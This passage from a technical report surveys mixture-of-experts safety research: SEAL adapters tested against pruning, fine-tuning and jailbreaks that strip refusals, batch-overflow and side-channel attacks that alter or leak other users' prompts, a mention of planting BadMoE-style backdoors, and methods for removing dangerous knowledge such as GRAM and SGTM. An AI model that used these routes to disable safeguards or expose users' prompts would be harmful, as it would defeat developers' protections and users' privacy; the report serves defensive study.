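Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer with the adapters on, $\pi_0$ is the probability with them off, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the adapters double the probability of the safe answer and halve that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63. A variant, SEAL++, adds a penalty for altering neurons that already respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, so that training does not overwrite existing safeguards.

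Meng and colleagues tested both versions on four models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their attackers could send harmful requests, fine-tune the model on 300 harmful examples, or prune it by switching off the neurons most involved in safety. The pruning could target the shared experts, the routed experts (those the router chooses from) or both. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer complied with the request.

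The largest improvement under combined fine-tuning and pruning was on Qwen1.5. When the attacker pruned both kinds of expert, the original model complied with 94.1 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 46.3 per cent for SEAL and 44.7 per cent for SEAL++.

These figures overstate the protection, because the attacker would succeed more often by pruning less. The fine-tuned SEAL++ model complied with 82.7 per cent of requests when only the routed experts were pruned, and with 72.5 per cent when nothing was pruned. The heavier pruning may have lowered measured compliance by making more answers confused, since the researchers count off-topic answers as failed attacks, but it is unlikely to have restored the safeguards. The average score they report on tests of general ability hardly changed, however, which counts against this explanation.

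The next table therefore gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with under the pruning option most effective for the attacker, which may be no pruning.

| Model | Requests only, original | SEAL++ | Pruning allowed, original | SEAL++ | Fine-tuning and pruning allowed, original | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 13.1 | 39.4 | 18.3 | 94.1 | 82.7 |
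| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 9.9 | 74.2 | 21.5 | 94.1 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 1.8 | 48.0 | 21.7 | 77.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 78.4 | 68.8 |

SEAL++ more than halved the compliance rate of three models when the attacker could only prune them, but lowered it by only 6 to 19 points when the attacker could also fine-tune. The defence is much more useful against people who can edit a model but not train it. The average score on five tests of general ability fell by at most 1.4 points.

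On Qwen3.5, the defence made the intact model safer but the pruned model less safe. When the attacker could prune, the defence raised the compliance rate from 7.5 to 15.3 per cent, and the rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals, from 39.1 to 49.2 per cent. GLM's rate for jailbreaks with pruning also rose slightly, from 58.7 to 60.0 per cent. Meng and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5's shared expert has only 512 neurons in each layer, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5's, and that most of the model's safeguards seem to be in the routed experts. They suspect that training the shared expert also changed the routing.

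Training shared experts rather than routed ones does matter. On Qwen1.5, the researchers also trained the three routed experts most involved in safety, using about as many adapter weights. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 27.5 to 22.2 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent when they trained the shared experts. Training both together lowered it to 8.2 per cent, or 4.8 per cent with both kinds of expert pruned. On jailbreaks, training the shared experts alone worked better. The paper's abstract attributes the 4.8 per cent to combining the method with router defences, but its results give that figure for training both kinds of expert, and its discussion leaves tests with router defences to future work.

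A developer has to apply SEAL before releasing the weights, since attackers can otherwise download the unprotected version. SEAL requires shared experts, so it cannot protect models without them, such as Mixtral. It could in principle protect Kimi K3, which has shared experts, but that model is 80 times as large as the biggest one tested.

Dense models avoid part of this problem because they have no router that could send a request past the safeguards and no experts to delete. But an attacker can fine-tune dense models too, and Meng and colleagues cite research that also traces safety to particular neurons in models that are not MoEs. They tested no dense models, so their results do not show that dense models are safer overall.

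### How one user's request can affect another's

Hosts usually process requests from many users together, in a batch. In a dense model, the requests in a batch do not affect one another's results. In an MoE model they can, if the software limits how many tokens each expert accepts. For a batch of $N$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ choices per token, a common limit is

$$\text{capacity}=\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{kCN}{n}\right).$$

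With a capacity factor $C$ of 1, every expert has just enough room if the load is perfectly even. A higher factor leaves spare room.

Suppose two users send two tokens each, all four are routed to the same expert, and the expert accepts only two. If the software assigns tokens in order, the first user's tokens fill the expert. The second user's tokens skip it and continue to the next layer, so the second user may get a different answer because of what the first user sent.

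Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this on a version of Mixtral with an added limit. The batch contained eight 12-token prompts, or 96 tokens in total. With $k=2$, $n=8$ and $C=1.6$, each expert accepted at most 38 tokens. The attacker wrote seven of the prompts, placed the victim's prompt last and could see the model's output probabilities. The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1. The model's most likely answer was originally "2", with a probability of 25.9 per cent, but the attacker's prompts changed it to "1".

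The demonstration was small, with one main target, though the same prompts also caused an error in one of two other sums. The attack failed when the capacity factor was 2 or more, when the victim's prompt came first, or when Mixtral ran on its default code, which sets no limit. Hayes and colleagues recommend removing the limit or, if that wastes too much computation, raising it and shuffling the order of each batch. The last two measures stopped their attack but do not guarantee protection.

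Later that year, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could use the same dependence to read another user's prompt. The attack targeted expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly. By guessing one character at a time and watching for small changes in the output, the attacker recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 characters in 1,000 common English words, using up to about 100 queries per character on average.

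Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems. Their test used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its routing method, rounded some of its numbers, and allowed only 27 characters. The attacker also has to work out which experts processed a token. Two layers of eight experts allow $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possibilities, while Mixtral's full 32 layers would allow $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. The researchers expect better methods to reduce this work. They suggest defending against the attack by keeping different users' data independent within a batch and adding randomness to the routing or the batch order.

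Capacity limits also complicate differentially private training, which has to bound the effect of each record separately. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that these limits make the result for one example depend on the others in its batch.

### Which serving designs are exposed

The host's software matters as much as the weights. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek drops no tokens in training or use, so its own service avoids the capacity problem. *Slicing and Dicing* describes dropless routing, a general method that handles uneven loads without discarding tokens. It adds that a capacity factor of 2, a common choice, makes overflow rarer but still possible.

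Another host could still add a capacity limit to the same weights. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes such limits to reduce delays from overloaded experts. It counts how many tokens different limits would drop in four open models, including OLMoE and Mixtral.

Expert-choice routing is a poor fit for text generation even without an attacker. If experts choose among all the tokens of a text, the choice for an early token depends on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that a model with nine MoE layers could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, if each token uses two of 16 experts on average. Mixtral, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash choose experts for each token instead.

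Newer methods for faster serving make requests depend on one another again, for a different reason. Loading an expert's weights takes time, and a batch uses many more experts than a single token does. If each token picks 8 of 128 experts at random, a batch of 16 tokens needs

$$128\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{16}\right)\approx 82$$

different experts. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, save time by giving each token only its first few choices and then letting it use experts that the host has already loaded for other tokens. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39 per cent on one model and 15 per cent on a larger one, with no significant loss of accuracy. Other users can affect a token's additional experts but not its first choices.

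*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) sets a single budget of experts for the whole batch. The software estimates how much each expert matters to each token, adds up the estimates for each expert and loads the experts with the highest totals. Suppose the budget is two experts. Expert 1 has a total of 9 and expert 2 has 7, each from several users, while expert 3 has 5, all from one user. The software leaves out expert 3 and sends that user's token to the next-ranked expert among those loaded. If the host had processed the request alone, the token would have used expert 3.

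Neither method discards a token, so a host that drops no tokens may still let one user's request influence another's answer. The experiments by Oncescu and colleagues and by Abbasi and colleagues concern speed and accuracy, and do not show that an attacker could exploit this influence. A cautious host could limit each batch to one customer's requests, but smaller batches use the hardware less efficiently.

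### What the choice of experts reveals

Even if users cannot affect one another's answers, the router's choices can expose what they write. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct text from only the list of experts chosen for each token. The lists came from gpt-oss-20b, which routes each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. On passages of 32 tokens, the network recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1 per cent.

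The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so about 17.6 bits are enough to identify one. The list of experts has room for as many as

$$24\log_2\binom{32}{4}\approx 363\text{ bits}.$$

The actual information content is lower, because the router picks some combinations more often than others and the layers' choices are related. Nuriyev and Kulp put it at no more than 206 bits per token, which is still ample to identify the token and some of its context.

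The attacker saw the routing choices in all 24 layers and trained on 100 million tokens of text matched with routing records. The researchers did not measure how well the method works on long texts or with some layers missing. Adding errors to the records made reconstructing the text harder but did not prevent it. A routing log that an owner shares with an auditor could therefore reveal customers' prompts. The researchers advise hosts to protect routing records as carefully as the text.

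An attacker without such a log may be able to infer the choices from the hardware. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *MoEcho* that running different experts leaves different traces in timing and memory use. Their attacker runs a program on the victim's machine and shares some of its resources. Attacks on graphics processors also require access to performance counters, which record how busy the processor is, or to shared memory structures. The attacker can estimate how many tokens each expert handles while the model reads a prompt, then follow which experts are used for each new token the model writes.

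Ding and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model, and inferred private details in artificial health records with 99.8 per cent success. The records followed set templates, and success fell sharply on prompts without a template. They also recovered 92.8 per cent of the tokens in the model's answers from a CPU and 82.5 per cent from a GPU. When they trained the attack on one kind of text and used it on another, they recovered 68 to 86 per cent of the answer tokens.

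Running four competing workloads on the machine also reduced the accuracy of tracking experts through memory, from 99.2 to 81.8 per cent on the ordinary processor and from 94.3 to 68.4 per cent on the graphics processor. Users on other cores did not affect timing through a processor core's private cache. All the tests used a single device, so they do not show how well the attacks would work on a model like Kimi K3, whose weights need many processors. Spreading experts over several devices may hide some traces, but Ding and colleagues warn that traffic between the devices could create others.

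*GATEBLEED* (2025) reports perfect accuracy in identifying which of two experts a processor had run. But one expert had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer, and the signal weakened as the experts became more alike. Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so this result does not apply directly to them.

Dense models can leak in a similar way if the software skips neurons that are inactive for a token. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on such a system inside a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to hide a customer's data from the owner of the computer. The attacker controlled the host computer and had the base model's weights. By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, the attacker could reconstruct prompts and answers almost word for word, while slowing the model by 3.7 to 7.2 per cent. The attack still worked when the model used a private adapter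 unknown to the attacker, but it required watching 400 neurons. A dense model that runs all its neurons for every token avoids this leak, because the leak comes from skipping work according to the input.

Wang, Li and Li found that fine-tuning leaves a recognisable pattern in how often a model uses each expert. An attacker who sees the router's choices and the output probabilities can recover this pattern by letting the model generate text freely, without any of the training text. The pattern was clearer when the adapters changed the attention weights than when they changed only the experts. Knowing which experts the fine-tuned model rarely uses would help an attacker plant a backdoor like BadMoE's, if they could also alter the weights.

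Hosts can reduce these leaks by restricting access to performance counters and by not letting strangers share a processor. They can also add dummy tokens so that the experts appear equally busy, though this requires more computation. *CipherGenome* (2026) tests such padding on an MoE model that reads DNA. Without padding, the number of tokens sent to each expert revealed which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Padding every expert in a layer to the load of the busiest one reduced this to 8.9 per cent and required 1.38 times as many token slots. Removing the signal completely took 2.71 times the resources of running without padding. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also balances the load on the experts, to hide the routing when a model works on encrypted prompts.

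## Removal: modules built in during pretraining

A model's owner can withhold a capability by suppressing it, which leaves it in the weights, or by removing it from them. A model that refuses questions about viruses may still contain detailed knowledge of them, and anyone who can retrain the weights may get it to answer. Deleting experts from an ordinary MoE model is an unreliable way to remove a capability, because the experts in such a model are not divided by subject. Several research groups have therefore changed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so that knowledge of a sensitive subject collects in a part the owner can delete.

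### How to tell removal from suppression

Suppression and removal look the same in ordinary testing because the model does badly on the subject either way. To tell them apart, testers briefly retrain the model on text about the subject and measure how fast the capability returns. A little text is enough if the weights still hold the knowledge; otherwise the model has to learn the subject again. Any model can learn a subject eventually, so the fair comparison is with a similar model that was never trained on it.

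Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran this test on models with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. To one that had learned biology, they applied RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal vectors on an unwanted subject. The model regained its original level in biology after training on 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the articles labelled as biology needed 85 million tokens to reach that level, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

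### Data filtering, the standard of comparison

Data filtering deletes text on a subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter version of their filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of those documents and put the harmless ones back.

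The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no harm to unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

Filtering takes one training run if everyone gets the same model, but more if a vetted virology laboratory should get different capabilities from the public. Each capability profile, the set of capabilities that one version of a model is meant to have, needs its own run. If the owner can include or leave out each of $n$ subjects, there are $2^n$ profiles, so four subjects require 16 training runs.

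Filtering also depends on good labels. Shilov and colleagues point out that a biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* work catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who uses it therefore discards more harmless text than dangerous text, and making the classifier less strict lets more dangerous text through.

### From labelled experts to masked gradients

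An early alternative was to give each kind of text its own expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. Each layer had one expert for each kind, and all of a document's tokens went to the expert that matched the document's label. To remove a kind of text, the researchers switched off its expert and used the remaining ones.

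In the researchers' smallest model, switching off an expert raised average perplexity on the affected text from 18.2 to 28.5. Models trained from scratch without that text scored 30.6, so switching off the expert had about 83 per cent of the effect of never training on the text. However, the attention weights were trained on every document, and the researchers warn that deleting an expert is not guaranteed to remove everything the model learned from the text.

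DEMix also needs a correct label on every document. If someone files a virology paper under general text, the general expert learns from it, and deleting the virology expert does not undo that.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights learn from which data, while letting all the weights help with the prediction. Training normally moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. In its simplest form, with weights $\theta$, gradient $g$, step size $\eta$ and mask $m$, the update is

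$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,(m\odot g),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Suppose a shared weight is 1.00 with a gradient of 2, a weight in the virology module is 0.50 with a gradient of 3, and the step size is 0.01. Ordinary training changes the two weights to 0.98 and 0.47. If the text is about virology and the mask is 0 for the shared weight, that weight stays at 1.00 and only the module learns.

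The masks affected more than the data they covered. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of a model's internal vectors, that entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption. They propose that the routed weights learn features that are also useful for related text. Because those weights are active on the related text, they already reduce the model's errors there, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. DEMix doesn't get this benefit because its virology expert is inactive on text without a virology label.

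Absorption can make gradient routing better than filtering when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. After an adjustment for the harm to performance on other stories, gradient routing did no better than RMU.

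A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave a mixed result. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small group of neurons and then deleted the neurons. The deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology text. The remaining damage was clearly greater for virology only after the researchers repaired the model with brief training on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents.

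### SGTM: cleaner separation, but a weak full version

Shilov and colleagues reduced this damage with selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients as they passed through the network, which also distorts how earlier layers learn. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then discards those for the weights that should not change. It also trains the model on some general text with the removable weights switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

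In the Wikipedia experiment, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The table shows how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, as a share of its full training. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

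| Model | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, removable part deleted | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The filtered models exceed 100 per cent on other subjects because they were trained on more text about those subjects within the same training budget. In the retraining test, the SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to regain its biology knowledge, as many as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model.

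Absorption also worked in a separate trial, in which the researchers removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model had as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models was far smaller than any current product.

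SGTM was less suited to serving two groups of users from one model. Before the deletion, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 15 per cent of the training, so a vetted biologist would have gained little from it. A looser version matched an ordinary model with 70 per cent of the training before the deletion and one with 12 per cent after it.

### How GRAM works

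Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) so that one model could serve many profiles. They carried out the work at the company AE Studio with the AI developer Anthropic and published it in July 2026. GRAM starts from a dense model and adds several small feed-forward networks beside the large one in each layer. The large network is the core block, and each small one is a module for a single subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

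$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

During training, the label on each batch of text decides which parts are active and which of them learn.

| Batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, and sometimes one random module | All active parts |
| Virology | Core and virology module | The module always, the core only on some batches |
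| No label | Core and all modules | All parts |

"Core" in the table includes the attention weights and everything else outside the modules. Turning on a random module for some general batches gets the model used to working with different modules switched on. In a test on children's stories, general performance without this step was clearly worse with a module on than with all of them off. Turning on a random module for every general batch caused the opposite problem, because the core came to depend on having a module active.

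After training, the owner chooses a profile, keeps the modules for its subjects, and deletes or switches off the others. The owner can also multiply a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Raising that number gradually restores the subject and has little effect on general text.

GRAM resembles an MoE model but has no learned router. Labels determine which modules are used during training and the owner chooses them afterwards, so every token passes through the core and the same modules. An MoE router selects experts separately for each token and may spread a subject over many of them. Roland and colleagues got similar results when they used LoRA adapters as the modules instead of feed-forward networks and trained the model in the same way.

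### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, which here means its average error in predicting the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare, since a small improvement late in training takes far more computation than the same improvement early on. They therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of steps after which an ordinary model trained on all the data reached loss $\ell$, and $\ell_0$ is that model's final loss, then

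$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{s(\ell)}{s(\ell_0)}.$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a loss of 3.00 on virology text. A model without the virology module has a loss of 3.15 on the same text, which the ordinary model reached after about 12,300 steps. The compute ratio is 12,300 / 20,000, or about 0.61. Owners want a ratio near 1 for the subjects they keep and a low ratio for those they remove.

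A low ratio can make a small increase in loss look large. In this example, the loss is only 5 per cent higher, and the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does three-fifths of the way through training.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used models with 26 million parameters and two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had its own module. Stories on the other 44 topics trained the core.

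One comparison method, MaxEnt, retrains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in stories on the unwanted topic. Another trains a model only on the 44 general topics and then adds a LoRA adapter for each of the other four topics. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers retrained each model on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
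|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. Retraining closed 38 per cent of the gap between GRAM's ratio on the removed topics and the ordinary model's, compared with 41 per cent for filtering and 89 per cent for MaxEnt. GRAM therefore recovered about as much as a model learning the topics for the first time would, while MaxEnt had mostly suppressed them. DEMix's low ratios on removed topics are weak evidence of removal, because its models were bad at everything. They had no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories.

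Turning the module off changed what GRAM wrote. Given a story opening in which a character called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the module on and about tiny robots in the fields with it off.

The results depend heavily on how often the core learns from the four special topics, as the next table shows.

| Special-topic batches that also train the core | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
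|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the core was trained on every batch, retraining brought the topics back almost completely, much as it did with MaxEnt. Removing a module is therefore not enough if the rest of the model was trained on the same text. The settings in the middle row remove the topics less thoroughly but produce a better model.

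### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and subjects closer to the real concern. Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics were dual-use subjects, meaning the same knowledge can help people do good or harm. The fourth subject was code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, which stood in for specialised or private code. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each subject. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that learning the format of a paper would not be counted as an effect of the modules.

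GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. Its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on. Turning the module off caused extra errors in sample sentences, mainly on specialised words such as "viral", but hardly affected the grammar.

To test resistance to retraining, the researchers trained each model on 512 passages from each missing subject, about 0.5 million tokens, for up to 200 passes, and recorded its best result. GRAM and the adapters resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

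Filtering needed five training runs for the five profiles in this test, which were general text alone and general text plus each subject. GRAM needed only one run, so it used a fifth of the computation. This saving depends entirely on the number of profiles, so an owner who wants only one saves nothing. GRAM's four modules also add about 197 million weights, roughly a quarter of the original model.

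Four modules can be switched on or off to give 16 profiles, whereas filtering would need a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues measured the profiles with no module, one module and all four, but report no results for the ten with two or three. With all four modules on, GRAM performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone. When the researchers instead switched on all four adapters together, performance fell in every category. They have no clear explanation for the difference, since neither GRAM nor the adapters had trained on labelled text with all four active.

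### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third experiment repeated the test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for larger models. Each model kept virology and lost the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering on the removed subjects, and the compute ratio for those subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, which removal leaves in place, while larger models gain more from the specialised text and so lose more without it.

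This trend is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary, larger models still perform better on the removed subjects than smaller ones. Compute ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size, but an owner worried about weapons needs to know what the model can do. A large model may be far less capable in the removed subjects than an unrestricted model of the same size and still be capable enough to be dangerous.

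Resistance to retraining also grew with model size, partly because of how the test worked. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 22 per cent of the text on each subject that the smallest ordinary model was trained on, but only 0.2 per cent for the largest. An attacker who could collect more text for a larger model would probably do better than the one in this test.

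The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches rather than to scale.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers hid the labels on half of the training text. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from any virology papers in it. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module active. In models with 400 million parameters, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60 after all the modules were deleted, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters (lower is better on these subjects). On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

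Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested the explanation directly. The result matters because real training sets contain far more text than anyone can label well. It is weakened by the way the researchers removed labels, which was without regard to content, so the labelled half was a fair sample of each subject. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an unusual technique described in plain language, and a module might have learned nothing similar from the labelled documents. Cloud and colleagues offer some evidence that routing can spread to related text, since their 20 virology tokens also affected predictions of other words.

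### Removing single documents

A module for each subject suits an owner with a short list of sensitive subjects, but is much less practical for someone who may have to remove any one of millions of documents, for example after a copyright complaint. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) object that with one module per source, the model grows with every source, and what it learns from one source cannot help it with another. GRAM partly avoids the second problem because its core learns from some of the special text. As for growth, GRAM has worked with up to 20 topics in the children's stories, though removal became somewhat weaker as the number rose.

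Ghosal and colleagues developed an alternative, NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each source uses 100 neurons from the pool. A random number generator seeded with the source's name selects the 100, so the model does not have to store a list. Two sources have only one or two of these neurons in common on average. Facts found in a single source tend to be stored in that source's own neurons, where other text interferes less, while facts that many sources repeat tend to be stored in the shared neurons.

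The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a source. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles repeated. The resulting model closely matched one trained without the article. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, retraining reversed an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than ten steps but did not reverse the removal.

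NULLs therefore removes what only one source contributed, which is what a publisher might ask for. It would work poorly for removing virology one paper at a time, because the papers repeat one another and the shared neurons would keep the common knowledge. A model owner would have to define all virology text as one source, and the researchers did not test this approach on dangerous knowledge.

### How far the evidence for GRAM goes

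In the main test, on four dual-use subjects, adapters on a filtered model did about as well as GRAM, and they are simpler to build. An owner with good labels who expects to switch on one subject at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that training on a small amount of special text in a single pass favours adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn a large subject. The case for GRAM therefore depends on its advantages when labels are incomplete or subjects are combined, and the evidence for both advantages comes from small models.

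Removing a module also leaves a good deal of the model's ability on that topic. The removed story topics had a compute ratio of 0.77, and even with half the labels missing, GRAM's best result was 0.60. Filtering with complete labels leaves a similar residue, so most of it is probably general language and knowledge from neighbouring subjects. Whether the residue is enough to do harm matters more to an owner than where it came from, and a compute ratio doesn't measure that. Loss on virology papers is a weak measure of whether a model can help someone plan an experiment, and the researchers did not test such tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

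The GRAM retraining test was mild. It used 0.5 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million, nearly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited adversary and that even filtered models should partly recover under a larger one. Their results show that GRAM is much harder to reverse than MaxEnt for someone with a few hundred documents, but not how well it would resist a well-funded group with a library of virology papers.

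The experiments also covered only pretraining. Commercial models are trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and this training could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. To keep knowledge of a subject out of the core, developers would presumably have to label the later training text too.

Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. A developer would have to decide which subjects to make removable before spending heavily on pretraining, and could not use GRAM on a model it had already trained. REX, by contrast, moves knowledge into removable experts after pretraining. With any of these methods, deleting a module restricts only people who cannot get it elsewhere, so the owner also has to keep the modules secure.

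### Could a model relearn what is missing?

A capable model might not need the deleted knowledge in its weights. A user could paste virology papers into the prompt, or the model could find them with a search tool or work out the missing facts by reasoning. Future models may also keep learning during use, in which case deleting a module would only delay a determined user.

Part of this objection has experimental support. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A safeguard added after pretraining helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. These experiments did not test whether a strong reasoning model could reconstruct a subject without any source text.

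On the forum LessWrong, Roland and colleagues replied that the objection applies equally to data filtering and that removal and filtering are both still useful. The developer of a hosted model can monitor what users put into the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. A user who has to supply millions of tokens of virology also needs far more computation than one who queries a model already trained on the subject, so removal never helps the attacker and usually hinders them.

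The point about cost holds for any model, but the point about monitoring holds only while the developer runs the model, because nobody can monitor what a person feeds to a downloaded copy. For an open-weight model, removal mainly forces the user to find and supply the right papers, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for a trained virologist.

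## Removal: moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

Removing knowledge of a subject from a finished model is harder than building in a removable module from the start, because training has already spread that knowledge across weights that also hold ordinary biology, general reasoning and English. Masking gradients at this stage would control where new knowledge goes but leave the old knowledge in place.

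The usual remedy is unlearning, which retrains the finished model to do badly on the unwanted subject. In October 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed an alternative for MoE models called REX (relocating into removable experts). The developer adds extra experts to a finished model, trains the model to rely on them for dangerous knowledge, and then deletes them (Jin, Ma et al., 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*).

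### A test for dangerous knowledge

Jin and colleagues measure removal with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published for this purpose in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A model whose score falls from 80 to 55 per cent has kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

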